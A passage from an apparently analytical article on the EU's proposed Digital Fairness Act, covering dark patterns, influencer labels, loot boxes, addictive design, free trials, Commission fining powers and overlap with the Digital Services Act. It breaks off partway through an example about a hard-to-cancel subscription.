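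A fashion shop might offer a discount to customers who sign up to its newsletter, with a button for accepting that reads "Yes, please" and one for declining that reads "No, I like paying too much". Neither label is false, and the sarcastic one would be hard to call aggressive. To use the directive's general clause, an authority would have to establish what professional diligence requires of newsletter forms and show that the wording appreciably impaired the customer's ability to decide. Article 10 does not mention professional diligence, so the authority would only have to show the design's likely effect. If the new part of the blacklist covered such buttons, the authority would not have to show any effect.

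Courts would have to work out what "manipulate" means, since much ordinary advertising also plays on people's feelings. The DSA, another EU law, already uses the word for online platforms. According to Ströbele Romero, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave a much easier example when she presented the proposal, a shop that falsely claims to have only five items left. The directive very likely prohibits that already, as a misleading action, so in such cases the new rule would mainly make a breach easier to prove.

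Consumers could also use the existing remedies, because a breach of Chapter III would count as an unfair practice. For example, a follower who bought an expensive cream after seeing an unlabelled advertisement could seek compensation, but she would still have to show that the missing label had caused her a loss.

### The new rules at a glance

The table lists the main rules of Chapter III. The rules on prices, subscriptions and human contact seem to fall between Articles 18 and 28, judging by the order in which the Commission presents the topics. The chapter also contains rules on AI shopping agents.

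| Subject | Article | Core duty or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns | 10 | No deceptive or manipulative interfaces; some designs banned in all circumstances |
| Influencers | 11 | A clear label on each commercial communication; no direct appeals to children to buy; brands must ensure compliance |
| Personalised advertising | 12 | No advertising based on profiling to known minors, or to anyone on the basis of sensitive data |
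| Personalised pricing | 13 | No profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to harm known minors or vulnerable consumers |
| Virtual currencies | 14 | Real-money value beside each item; currencies switched off by default for minors |
| Loot boxes and pay-to-win | 15–16 | No sale to minors |
| Addictive design | 17 | A way for consumers to switch the features off |
| Prices | 18–28 | Transparency about pricing |
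| Subscriptions | 18–28 | A reminder before a free trial ends; no paid contract without express confirmation; information about automatic renewal |
| Human contact | 18–28 | A way for consumers to reach a person |
| Circumvention | 29 | No conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter |

The prohibitions in Articles 12 and 13 would not affect most personalised advertising. According to Ströbele Romero, a Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remained a lawful business model.

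### Influencers and what counts as payment

The proposal defines influencers as traders who use their popularity with an audience to promote products "in exchange for payment". Companies often give influencers a free hotel stay or a handbag instead of money, so who counts as an influencer depends partly on whether "payment" includes such benefits.

The directive's blacklist prohibits undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content. The German fashion retailer Peek & Cloppenburg let a women's magazine use its photographs free of charge for an article promoting one of its shopping events. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that payment includes any benefit with a monetary value, if there is a definite link between the benefit and the promotion. If the Court reads the new definition the same way, the hotel stay would count when the influencer received it in return for posts. A gift sent without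 any agreement would be harder to classify.

Under Article 11, influencers also could not market dangerous products or anything that cannot legally be advertised, or present a product as suitable for children when it is not. The article repeats the blacklist's ban on urging children to buy.

### Prices and purchases in games

Article 14 requires traders to show the real value of items in a game, or an estimate of it. The estimate is necessary because the price of a virtual coin usually depends on how many the player buys. If a game sells 500 coins for €5 and 3,000 for €20, a sword for 450 coins costs €4.50 with coins from the small pack and €3 with coins from the large one. The trader would have to show one of these amounts or something in between, and always choosing the lower one would make the sword look cheaper than it is for most beginners. Even a correct price beside the sword would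 not show that a player who wants only the sword has to buy at least 500 coins.

In its March 2026 checklist, BEUC asked the Commission for a complete ban on paid virtual currencies, paid loot boxes and "pay-to-win" features, which let players buy an advantage over others. The Commission limits the bans on loot boxes and pay-to-win to minors, and requires a parent's approval for minors' virtual currencies. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) reports that the leaked draft would also have let players of any age switch loot boxes off.

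For players, the biggest open question is how many games would count as aimed at minors, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). The rule on virtual currencies applies to products that are directed at minors or "known to be used by" them. There is little doubt that it would cover a cartoon game for eight-year-olds. But teenagers play almost every popular online game, including some rated for adults, and most publishers know it. Read literally, "known to be used by" would cover nearly the whole online games market, and companies would need a way to tell which players are under 18.

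### Addictive design and the off switch

According to Ströbele Romero, the proposed rule covers features that can lead to excessive or compulsive use, such as endless scrolling, autoplay, misleading push notifications and daily "streaks", which count consecutive days of app use and reset after a missed day. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the DFA and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the articles that create rights and duties, as opposed to the recitals.

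The KIDS Act would ban these features for children. When journalists asked Virkkunen why the DFA did not do the same for adults, she said the features could harm adults too, but many adults liked them. She mentioned people who keep up a streak to exercise or learn a language. She said consumers should have the choice, and the option to switch the features off would have to be "very visible".

Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, objects that this shifts the responsibility to users, and wants the features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal makes the same complaint. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak fears that the rule will work like cookie banners, with every app asking users on arrival which addictive features they accept. The switch could therefore fail because companies bury it in a menu where few people will find it, or because they show it to every visitor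 and most click it away.

Virkkunen's argument supports letting people use streaks. It does not justify turning such features on by default, because a language learner could switch the streak on with one tap. It is also a weak defence of misleading notifications, which hardly anyone enjoys.

ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, rejects the whole category of "addictive design" as made up, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and nobody can diagnose it. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might equally describe books or television. The clinical objection has limited force, because consumer law protects people from commercial pressure whether or not they are ill. The objection to the definition is stronger, because most companies try to get people to use their products more, and the proposed wording gives them little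 help in judging when they have gone too far. Naming particular features solves this problem only for those features.

### Free trials that cost one euro

The rule on free trials would fill one of the gaps identified in the Fitness Check. Christoph Busch welcomes it in the statements by Busch and colleagues. The company would have to remind a customer when her trial was ending, and a paid contract would be formed only if she then expressly confirmed that she wanted one.

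Busch also found a loophole in the rule, which applies only to trials that are entirely free. A streaming service could still charge €1 for the first month and then let the subscription continue at €13 a month. He wants Parliament and the Council to extend the rule to trials with a symbolic price.

Without that amendment, an authority might try to use Article 29, which bans circumvention. A company that had offered free trials for years and introduced the €1 charge in the week the law took effect would appear to be avoiding the rule. But it could answer that it was complying with Chapter III, because the chapter does not regulate paid trials. An express rule would be safer, though legislators would have to decide how low a price must be to count as symbolic.

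Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers* reports that the proposal would also make digital contracts easier to cancel. That would help customers who confirmed and later changed their minds.

### Adding new bans by delegated act

The directive's blacklist consists of misleading and aggressive practices, and the proposal adds a Part III on deceptive design. The leaked draft described by Euronews contained ten such practices. If all ten are in the adopted text, the list would grow from 47 entries to 57.

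Article 10(3) would let the Commission add practices to Part III, or modify those already there, by delegated act. Article 17 would give it a similar power over addictive features. By contrast, the lawmakers of 2005 stated in a recital that only a revision of the directive could change its list.

Delegated acts would let the Commission change the rules much faster. It proposed the directive on environmental claims and durability in March 2022, and traders had to comply with the resulting blacklist entries from September 2026, four and a half years later. A delegated act does not need a full legislative procedure, and under a regulation it does not need to be transposed into national law. It enters into force unless Parliament or the Council objects, usually within two months. Either institution can extend that period or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

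The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute about the limits of this power. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows lawmakers to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. In the leading judgment, from 2012, the Court of Justice annulled rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders that the Council had adopted under a power to supplement an existing law. The rules, including those on stopping ships and where to take people rescued at sea, involved political choices between conflicting interests and affected fundamental rights. The Court held that such choices belong to the legislature.

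Whether a new blacklist entry involves a choice of that kind depends on what it prohibits. If the Commission banned the sofa shop's trick of renewing an expired discount under another name, it would only be applying a decision that Parliament and Council had already made, because Article 10(1) prohibits interfaces that are likely to deceive. If it banned brightly coloured "buy" buttons, it would be prohibiting something that many courts would have considered lawful, and traders could reasonably argue that elected lawmakers should decide. The limit is even less clear for addictive features, because the use of so many products could be called "excessive".

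EU laws differ in what they let the Commission change by delegated act. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, lets it update the platforms' duties this way after a market investigation. The AI Act lets it add to the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, but only Parliament and the Council can add a prohibited practice. A blacklist entry resembles the AI Act's prohibitions more than its high-risk list, though the consequences for a trader are usually less serious.

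Sibony and colleagues, who advocated such a power in an earlier article, *Back to the Future-Proof*, propose moving it from Articles 10 and 17 to Article 5, so that it covers the whole blacklist. The narrower power is hard to justify on grounds of consumer protection, because consumers lose as much money to a trick on the telephone as to the same trick on a website.

This solution would strengthen the objection under Article 290. For interfaces, Article 10(1) at least gives the Commission a fairly specific prohibition. For all other practices, the Commission would have to rely on the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and on the general clause, which could cover almost any selling method. Parliament and Council could reduce the problem by adding criteria to Article 5, such as requiring that authorities or courts in several countries have already found the practice unfair. That would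 slow the Commission down, but the process would still be much faster than passing new legislation.

The four scholars call the title a misnomer because it hides the rules on offline trade. The proposal's full title mentions the "offline and digital single market", but hardly anyone will use it. The scholars reject the defence that a title may send a political message, and they consider the DSA an awkward precedent because it does not cover all digital services either. "Digital fairness" is already the heading of Chapter III, and they suggest that any further emphasis could go into the recitals.

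### Repeal and the start of the new rules

Several EU laws refer to the UCPD. The Commission proposes a clause that would treat every such reference as a reference to the new regulation, instead of amending each law. For example, the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions allows consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many people at once, but only over breaches of the laws listed in its annex, which include the UCPD. The clause would let these organisations sue over breaches of the DFA as well, including Chapter III. The effect on the DSA is less straightforward, because the DSA's ban on dark patterns excludes practices covered by the UCPD.

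The clause applies only to EU legislation. References in national statutes to the old national rules would remain until national parliaments changed them. The DFA cannot delete the German or Dutch provisions that transpose the directive, although courts would have to apply the DFA wherever the two conflicted. Each state would have to repeal the duplicate provisions and make its rules on authorities, court procedures and penalties refer to the DFA. If a state was late, traders there would still have to obey the DFA, but an authority might be unable to fine them if national law penalised only breaches of the old national provisions.

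Under Article 40, the DFA would apply 12 months after entering into force, so the directive would have to remain in effect until then to avoid a gap. Authorities would presumably judge an advertisement by the rules in force when it appeared, so cases under the old law would continue for some years.

Companies would have 12 months to prepare, which is short compared with the two years the GDPR gave them and the 15 months the DSA gave most of them. A shop that already follows the directive would have to change little in its ordinary advertising. A streaming service would have to rebuild its sign-up and trial pages, add a switch for autoplay and check its designs against the new blacklist, in every language it uses. Small shops depend on the companies that make their website software, and could not start until those companies had finished. According to a timetable cited in the collection by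 Busch and colleagues, the DFA would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Companies therefore have more than 12 months to prepare, though they do not yet know the final text.

### The Simplification Directive

The Commission proposed a companion law, COM(2026) 1110, on the same day. It would amend the CRD and the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that covers cookies and unsolicited marketing messages, among other things. The Commission says it wants to amend the CRD to reduce traders' administrative burdens while maintaining consumer protection in the digital sphere. Its call for evidence had raised the ideas of repeating less mandatory information to returning customers and changing the right to withdraw from certain subscriptions. Consumers would lose little from less repetition, but narrowing the right of withdrawal would weaken their rights and be harder to describe as mere simplification.

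The Commission intends the two proposals to be read together, and the DFA itself contains some of the simplification, such as the exemption for influencers' addresses. But the companion law is a directive, so each member state would have to transpose it. The DFA's new duties could therefore start to apply throughout the EU on the same day, while traders receive the promised relief at different times in different countries.

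The Commission wants to delete the CRD's special rule on online interfaces for financial services, which has applied only since June 2026. If a state removed its version of the rule before the DFA applied, people taking out loans online would have only the UCPD's general rules to protect them from manipulative design until then. Parliament and Council would have to coordinate the dates of the two laws to prevent this.

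## How the Commission would investigate and fine traders itself

A separate proposal, COM(2026) 1120, sets out the procedure for fining traders at EU level and would replace the current Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation. In certain very large cases, Article 30(4) of the DFA would let the Commission use the powers in Chapter III of the new CPC Regulation against traders who break the DFA's rules.

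### How national authorities handle cross-border cases today

The present regulation has applied since 17 January 2020. Parliament approved it by 591 votes to 95, according to the legislative database Parltrack. In the simplest case, one authority asks another for help. If a shop in Ireland misleads customers in Spain, the Spanish authority can ask its Irish counterpart to investigate or stop the practice.

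Larger cases lead to a "coordinated action". An authority, the Commission or an approved consumer organisation issues an alert, and the authorities concerned decide whether to act together. Each then investigates under its own powers. The European Commission's *Consumer protection cooperation regulation*, a page on the present system and its reform, lists among these powers mystery shopping, asking banks and domain registrars who is behind a website, and ordering the removal of sites that host scams. The authorities may set out their findings in a common position and invite the trader to offer commitments to change its practices and sometimes to compensate customers. If the offer is inadequate or the trader does not keep its commitments, each authority can take enforcement measures in its own country.

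Under Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017), the authorities concerned act "by consensus", so a cautious authority can delay the others or water down their position.

The Commission coordinates the biggest actions and has gradually taken on more of the work. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission investigations under the CPC Regulation* explains that in cases against very large platforms and other major online companies, the Commission now handles all communication with the company, although the proceedings are still in the network's name. A company may therefore negotiate with Commission officials for a year or more, knowing that they cannot fine it if the talks fail.

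### Twenty-one airlines and their climate claims

In June 2023 BEUC complained to the Commission and the network about airlines that suggested passengers could make up for a flight's emissions by paying extra for climate projects or alternative fuels. The authorities, led by those of Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, wrote to 20 airlines in April 2024. In November 2025, 21 airlines, among them Air France, Lufthansa and Ryanair, promised to stop claiming in their advertising that such payments could neutralise the emissions of a particular flight.

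The airlines' promises gave passengers across Europe clearer advertising without 27 sets of court proceedings. But the result took 29 months from the complaint, and the network imposed no fine. An airline that had used the claims for years kept whatever it had earned from them. No court decided whether the claims had been unlawful, so the case gave other industries little guidance. The EU had adopted the blacklist entry on offset-based claims before the airlines made their promises.

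Euroconsumers (2026), a group of national consumer organisations, regards such problems as built into the system. It says authorities apply the same rules unevenly because some are far more active than others. It also complains that authorities do not have to tell consumer organisations what happened to their alerts, and says this can be used to obstruct private lawsuits.

The new regulation would keep coordinated actions and try to speed them up. The Commission proposes deadlines for the main procedural steps and a stronger mechanism for imposing penalties jointly. These changes could matter more to most traders than the Commission's own powers, because national authorities would still handle most cross-border cases.

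### Which cases the Commission could take over

The DFA lets the Commission use its powers only against a "widespread infringement with a Union dimension". If the present thresholds stay, the practice must harm, or be likely to harm, consumers' collective interests in at least 18 EU countries that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population (about 300 million people).

The number of countries is often the harder test. A practice confined to the 17 largest member states would fail it despite affecting about 94% of the EU's population, whereas one confined to the 18 smallest would pass it but affect only about a fifth of the population. Most global apps would easily pass both tests because they show the same screens everywhere. A large retailer with shops in a dozen countries would fail the country test, however many customers it had misled.

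The new regulation may also require more than the present definition. The Commission says its powers are meant for "very large-scale cases with a major impact" on consumers across the single market. *EU mulls change in key consumer protection law to strengthen enforcement* (Brandstätter, 2026) had already reported in April that an official spoke of the biggest cross-border cases. A harmless breach, such as an influencer network using "ad" instead of "advertisement" in 20 countries, could meet the population test without having a major impact on anyone.

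The Commission would probably not have to act on every case that met the threshold. It chooses which cases to pursue in competition law, and with limited staff it would have to do the same here. National authorities would then need to deal with the practices it did not pursue.

### From opening a case to the court's judgment

Today even the largest coordinated action requires the national authorities to agree. The Commission would gain little from direct powers if it still needed their agreement, so it would presumably open its own cases.

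The Commission calls the new powers "investigation and sanctioning powers". In competition cases, it can demand documents, interview people who consent and inspect business premises. Consumer cases also need other tools, because an official has to take out a subscription and try to cancel it to find out whether cancelling is hard. The most useful evidence is often in the tests a company ran before choosing a design. If a streaming service tried two cancellation pages and kept the one on which more people gave up, its figures would largely prove the design's effect.

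A trader would have the rights that EU law guarantees to anyone facing an adverse decision by the Commission. Under Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, these include a hearing before the decision, access to the file and a statement of reasons. In competition cases, the Commission sends its objections in writing, the company replies and may ask for an oral hearing, and the commissioners then adopt the decision collectively. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In a consumer case, such an offer would have a different value if the Commission could impose a fine.

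A trader could challenge the decision before the General Court in Luxembourg, normally within two months, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judgment would apply throughout the EU and, unlike the airlines' promises, would clarify for other companies what the law requires.

A fine might not come quickly. The Commission opened its competition case over Google's shopping service in November 2010, fined the company €2.4 billion in June 2017, and won the final appeal in September 2024. Consumer cases should be simpler, because the Commission would not have to define a market or prove dominance. But a company facing a fine of several hundred million euros would still have a strong incentive to contest each step.

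### The fines in Article 35

Article 35 of the DFA contains two ceilings on fines, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. The Commission could fine a trader up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Article 35(6)). In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would still have to be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the member states concerned, or €2 million if that turnover is unknown (Article 35(3) and (4)).

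For a marketplace with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €1 billion from the states concerned, the Commission's ceiling would be 6% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million. The national ceiling could be as low as 4% of the €1 billion, or €40 million. If ten states each accounted for €100 million of that €1 billion and each applied the 4% to its own share, each ceiling would be €4 million and the total would still be €40 million.

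| Trader | Worldwide turnover | Turnover in the states concerned | Commission's ceiling | Lowest permitted national ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global marketplace | €10 billion | €1 billion | €600 million | €40 million |
| Retailer that sells only in those states | €1 billion | €1 billion | €60 million | €40 million |
| Seller that discloses only its worldwide turnover | €100 million | Unknown | €6 million | €2 million |

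The marketplace's maximum fine rises fifteenfold. Raising the rate from 4% to 6% multiplies it by 1.5, and using worldwide instead of regional turnover multiplies it by ten. The increase is therefore largest for American and Asian companies that earn most of their money outside the states concerned. The maximum fine for a retailer that sells only in those states would rise by half.

The threshold also means that a small expansion can greatly raise the maximum fine. If the marketplace used the same fake discounts in the 17 largest member states, it would face national fines with a ceiling that could be as low as €40 million. If it then extended the discounts to Slovakia, which has only about 1% of the EU's population, the ceiling could rise to roughly €600 million.

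Member states may set higher maximum fines than Article 35 requires. Poland's consumer authority can already fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for harming consumers' collective interests. The actual fine must be proportionate to the infringement, so it may be well below the maximum. The 6% ceiling would still matter in negotiations, because a company that might gain €100 million from a misleading design could still profit after a maximum fine of €40 million.

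### Traders outside the EU

Authorities have difficulty enforcing a decision against a seller in Shenzhen or Ohio that has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. The seller can ignore their letters and leave the fine unpaid.

The new CPC Regulation would therefore require non-EU traders to appoint a representative in the EU (a legal representative, according to Xinhua) to cooperate with national authorities and the Commission. Authorities could send their questions and decisions to this representative, so a trader could no longer plausibly claim never to have received them.

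The duty to appoint a representative would do less to secure payment. Unless the representative were liable for the trader's breaches or held money on its behalf, the authority would still have to find the trader's assets. A large platform would probably pay anyway to stay in the market. Collecting fines from small marketplace sellers would be harder. If the duty covered all of them, hundreds of thousands might share a few agencies that knew little more than their names and e-mail addresses.

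*Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026), by the retail association EuroCommerce, asks for a stronger sanction, an EU instrument to temporarily limit or suspend a trader's access to the market. EUbusiness' *EuroCommerce calls for stronger and smarter enforcement of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) quotes the association's director general, Christel Delberghe, as saying that European retailers compete with operators that ignore EU rules "but can still easily access our market". The Commission did not include such a suspension among the main measures it announced. National authorities can already have a website blocked as a last resort, but blocking a seller's page on a marketplace achieves little if the seller can open another the next day.

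### Which consumer laws the Commission could enforce

The annex to the current CPC Regulation lists more than twenty EU laws that the network enforces. The Commission's own powers would cover fewer of them, because it believes it can fine traders only for breaching directly applicable rules.

| Law | Form | Who could fine in the largest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, including the rules taken over from the UCPD | Regulation | Commission |
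| Geo-blocking, air fares and passenger rights | Regulations | Possibly the Commission |
| Consumer Rights Directive and Unfair Contract Terms Directive | Directives | National authorities |
| Price indication, package travel and sales of goods | Directives | National authorities |

The uncertainty in the second row comes from the title of COM(2026) 1120, which the Commission's explanatory memorandum for the DFA gives in full. COM(2026) 1120 would amend seven regulations. One bans unjustified geo-blocking, where a shop turns away customers because of the country they live in. Another governs air services, including how airlines display fares, and the other five protect passengers on planes, ships, buses and trains. All seven are directly applicable, so the Commission could in principle enforce them, which may be why it wants to amend them. But the title also lists the EU's whistleblower protection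 directive, which the Commission could not enforce against a trader, so the amendments may equally have another purpose.

The division between the laws would be awkward in ordinary cases. When a shop announces a price reduction, the Price Indication Directive generally requires it to state the lowest price of the previous 30 days. A marketplace that raised its prices for a week and then advertised a "discount" back to the old level, without stating that 30-day price, would breach this rule and very likely mislead consumers too. Under the DFA, the Commission could fine the marketplace for misleading consumers but not for leaving out the 30-day price, which would be easier to prove.

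National authorities would keep every domestic case and all cross-border cases below the threshold, whichever law applied. National courts would still hear consumers' individual claims for refunds or damages. A Commission fine would not by itself return money to the people who had overpaid, although commitments from the trader might.

### Capacity and independence

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2016) for the present regulation included direct enforcement powers for the Commission among its options, but the law adopted in 2017 left enforcement to the member states. Groups that rarely agree have since supported the idea. BEUC's *Strengthening the coordinated enforcement of consumer protection rules* (2022) asked for a Commission role in EU-wide infringements, and EuroCommerce wanted the Commission to have a stronger mandate for some of them. The consultancy Vulcan Consulting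 reports that national authorities, frustrated by slow procedures, indicated in a consultation that they would welcome stronger central powers.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the conditions for giving the Commission these powers. BEUC's *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) supported cases led by the Commission but called for more independence, staff and funding. A case against one global platform can occupy a team for years, and officials who now coordinate national authorities would have to gather evidence that stands up in court. If the Commission took on three or four such cases at once without more staff, its coordination of national authorities could suffer.

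The opposite risk is that national authorities do less because they expect the Commission to act. KKV's *Public consultation*, a submission by Finland's competition and consumer authority, asked that new cooperation mechanisms not undermine national enforcement priorities. Euroconsumers would give the Commission direct powers but keep national authorities responsible below a threshold, as the proposal does. This division settles who is responsible, but it would not help a poorly staffed authority handle its share.

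Independence is the more difficult issue, because the commissioners who would decide on a fine also propose laws and negotiate trade agreements with the countries where many of the largest companies are based. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission delayed a competition fine on Google for several days because its trade commissioner objected. It then fined Google €2.95 billion. Either side can cite the episode, since the objection delayed the fine but did not prevent it.

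The Commission has fined companies in competition cases for decades, and national consumer authorities are not always independent of politics either. France's, for example, is part of the economics ministry. The EU courts review the Commission's decisions, but this mainly helps companies it has fined. It does little for consumers when the Commission quietly decides not to open a case. Publishing reasons for rejecting complaints, or creating a separate enforcement body, would address this better, though a new agency would take years to build.

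### The risk of double punishment

EU law prohibits punishing someone twice for the same offence, a principle known as *ne bis in idem*. In 2022, BEUC asked for clarity on how the principle applies to cross-border consumer cases. The question became more pressing when the case over Italy's €5 million fine on Volkswagen for its emissions software reached the Court of Justice.

German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, while the company was still challenging Italy's earlier fine in court, and the German fine became final first. In 2023 the Court held that a fine for unfair commercial practices can count as a criminal penalty under the rule against double punishment, whatever national law calls it. If the facts were identical, Italy could not keep its fine once the German one was final. The Court allows exceptions where clear rules provide for two sets of proceedings, the authorities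 coordinate them, and the penalties together remain proportionate, but Italy and Germany had not coordinated theirs.

Without a rule on which authority acts first, a small national fine could thus hinder a large European one. Proceedings can easily overlap, as they did for the fashion retailer Shein. In May 2025 the CPC network notified the company of several suspected infringements, including fake discounts. In July France fined it €40 million for misleading discounts. If the Commission could then have fined Shein for the same discounts throughout the EU, it would have had to exclude the French sales or show that the two penalties met the Court's conditions.

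A single decision by the Commission would reduce the problem if national authorities had to stand aside once it opened a case. Under EU competition law, national authorities lose the power to apply the EU competition rules to the same conduct once the Commission opens proceedings. The same rule in consumer law would protect traders from parallel fines, but it could also shield them from any fine while the Commission investigated. Under such a rule, France could not have fined Shein in July 2025 if the Commission had opened a case against the company in May.

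## How the proposal fits with the Digital Services Act

The Commission can already fine some companies for manipulative design. The DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans dark patterns on online platforms and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, the same maximum as in the DFA. An online platform is a service that stores material for its users and distributes it to the public, such as a social network, an app store or a marketplace on which other companies sell. A shop that sells only its own stock is not a platform. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU count as "very large" and have extra duties.

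### What the DSA's ban leaves out

Article 25(1) of the DSA prohibits platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 25(2) exempts practices "covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR. This exemption is broad because the UCPD applies to almost everything a company does to sell to consumers, and the GDPR applies to requests for consent to use personal data. For example, a pre-ticked insurance box at a marketplace's checkout falls under the UCPD, and a cookie banner falls mostly under the GDPR.

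Lawyers can read "covered" in two ways. On the broad reading, Article 25 exempts every commercial practice towards consumers, whether or not the UCPD prohibits it. On the narrow reading, it exempts only practices that the UCPD prohibits, so it could still apply to a design that the UCPD allows. The wording favours the broad reading. But the DSA's recitals list a service that is much harder to cancel than to join as an example of a dark pattern, and on the broad reading Article 25 would hardly ever apply to that. In May 2026, the DSA Observatory called the relationship between the two laws "currently unclear" and warned that this could undermine enforcement.

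Even on the broad reading, Article 25 applies when the people affected are not acting as consumers or are not making a decision about a product. Traders who sell through a marketplace, for example, are users of the platform but not consumers, and people who report illegal posts are not buying anything. According to the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody, the Commission and Ireland's media regulator have been examining whether some platforms designed their reporting tools to confuse and discourage people who want to report content.

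The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X in late 2025, was partly for deceptive design. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that regulators objected that X's blue checkmarks could expose users to scams and manipulation. X sells the checkmarks, but the people at risk were mainly other users, who might trust an account because it had one.

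In October 2025 an Amsterdam court applied the DSA to another choice that involves no purchase. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed not based on profiling, but switched them back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued. The court regarded the switch as a dark pattern and ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice.

### How the DFA would widen the exemption

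The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on promoting fair business-to-consumer commercial practices* (2026) would turn references to the UCPD into references to the DFA. Article 25(2) of the DSA would then exempt whatever the DFA covers. The DFA covers more than the UCPD because it treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision and has its own rules on addictive features.

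In the Amsterdam case, Article 25 can currently apply because it is doubtful whether choosing a feed is a transactional decision. Under the DFA, Meta could argue that a profiled feed keeps people on the app, so the DFA covers the practice and Article 25 does not. This would be an awkward defence, since Meta would be relying on a law that might prohibit the same conduct. But if it succeeded, the claimant or authority would have to start again under the DFA.

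Users would not necessarily lose protection, because Article 10 of the DFA contains a similar ban, but the fines could be lower. Suppose a medium-sized platform has a worldwide turnover of €500 million, including €100 million in the five countries where it uses a manipulative design. Under the DSA, the maximum fine is 6% of €500 million, or €30 million. In a coordinated national case under the DFA, the maximum could be as low as 4% of €100 million, or €4 million. The Commission could not apply its own 6% ceiling, because five countries are too few.

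The exemption affects only the ban in Article 25(1). The Commission's cases on addictive design could continue because they rely mainly on Article 28, on the protection of minors, and Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services.

More specific EU rules override the UCPD where the two conflict, while Article 25 of the DSA does not apply to practices the UCPD covers. If the DFA keeps the directive's rule, a company might argue that each law gives way to the other. A court would probably reject this, since the DSA's exemption is explicit. Parliament and Council could settle the matter by rewriting Article 25(2), for instance to exempt only practices that the DFA prohibits.

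### The overlapping rules compared

| Rule | Who is bound | What it prohibits or requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 25(1) | Online platforms | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their free and informed decisions |
| DFA Article 10 | Every trader with an online interface | No interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour; some designs banned in all circumstances |
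| DSA Articles 26(3) and 28(2) | Online platforms | No advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, or to known minors |
| DFA Article 12 | Traders, except platforms already under those DSA rules | The same two bans |
| DSA Article 26(2) | Online platforms | A tool that lets users declare a post to be advertising |
| DFA Article 11(2) | Influencers who post on platforms | A duty to use that tool |

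Enforcement works the same way for all three subjects. Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the very large platforms, and national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise the smaller platforms established in their countries. The Commission and the coordinators can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Under the DFA, national consumer authorities and courts would handle most cases and the Commission would handle only the largest. Fines would be subject to the 6% and 4% ceilings already described.

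A consumer authority can often act in the country where the customers live, which matters when a platform's home regulator is slow. France fined Shein in 2025 even though the retailer's European company is in Dublin. Under the DSA, the French authorities would have had to leave the case to the Commission or to Ireland.

Article 10 of the DFA would also apply to small platforms. The DSA exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million from Articles 25, 26 and 28, unless they are very large platforms. An authority would not have to find anyone who had been deceived, because Article 10 only requires that a design be "likely" to deceive. But Article 10 would protect only consumers, while the DSA also protects businesses that use a platform.

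### Advertising and influencer labels

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes Article 12 as extending the DSA's two advertising bans beyond platforms. This would newly affect companies such as news sites, streaming services and many apps. Under the GDPR, a pregnancy app, for example, can use sensitive health data for advertising if the user explicitly consents. The DSA makes no exception for consent, and if courts read Article 12 the same way, the app would have to stop using the data for advertising even if the user had agreed.

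Article 12 could also affect advertising on platforms. The DSA binds the platform that shows an advertisement but not the company that chose its audience. If a clinic gives a social network a list of diabetes patients and asks it to target them, the network breaks the DSA by using the list to profile them. The clinic could be in breach of the DFA, because the exemption in Article 12 is for platforms.

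The rules on influencer labels fit together more neatly, because the DSA binds the platform and the DFA would bind the person posting. The DSA authorities deal with platforms that provide no tool for declaring advertising, while the consumer authorities would deal with influencers who don't use the tool. An influencer posting on her own website would still need a label under the DFA, even though she would have no platform tool.

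The DFA's prescribed wording could conflict with the labels platforms already use. Article 11(1) prescribes "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", while Instagram's tool produces "paid partnership". An influencer who relied on the tool would satisfy Article 11(2) but might breach Article 11(1). She could type the prescribed term into each post, though it would be simpler for platforms to change their labels. Because the DSA requires a clear marking but not those words, the DFA would need to require platforms to make that change or accept their existing labels.

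### A subscription that is hard to cancel

A marketplace with 60 million monthly users across the EU sells a €6-a-month membership that includes free delivery. An independent shop in Ghent sells coffee by subscription to customers in Belgium only. Both use the same design. Customers can join in two clicks, but to leave they have to find a small link at the bottom of the settings page, click through five screens of offers and warnings, and then call a phone line that is open only on weekday mornings.

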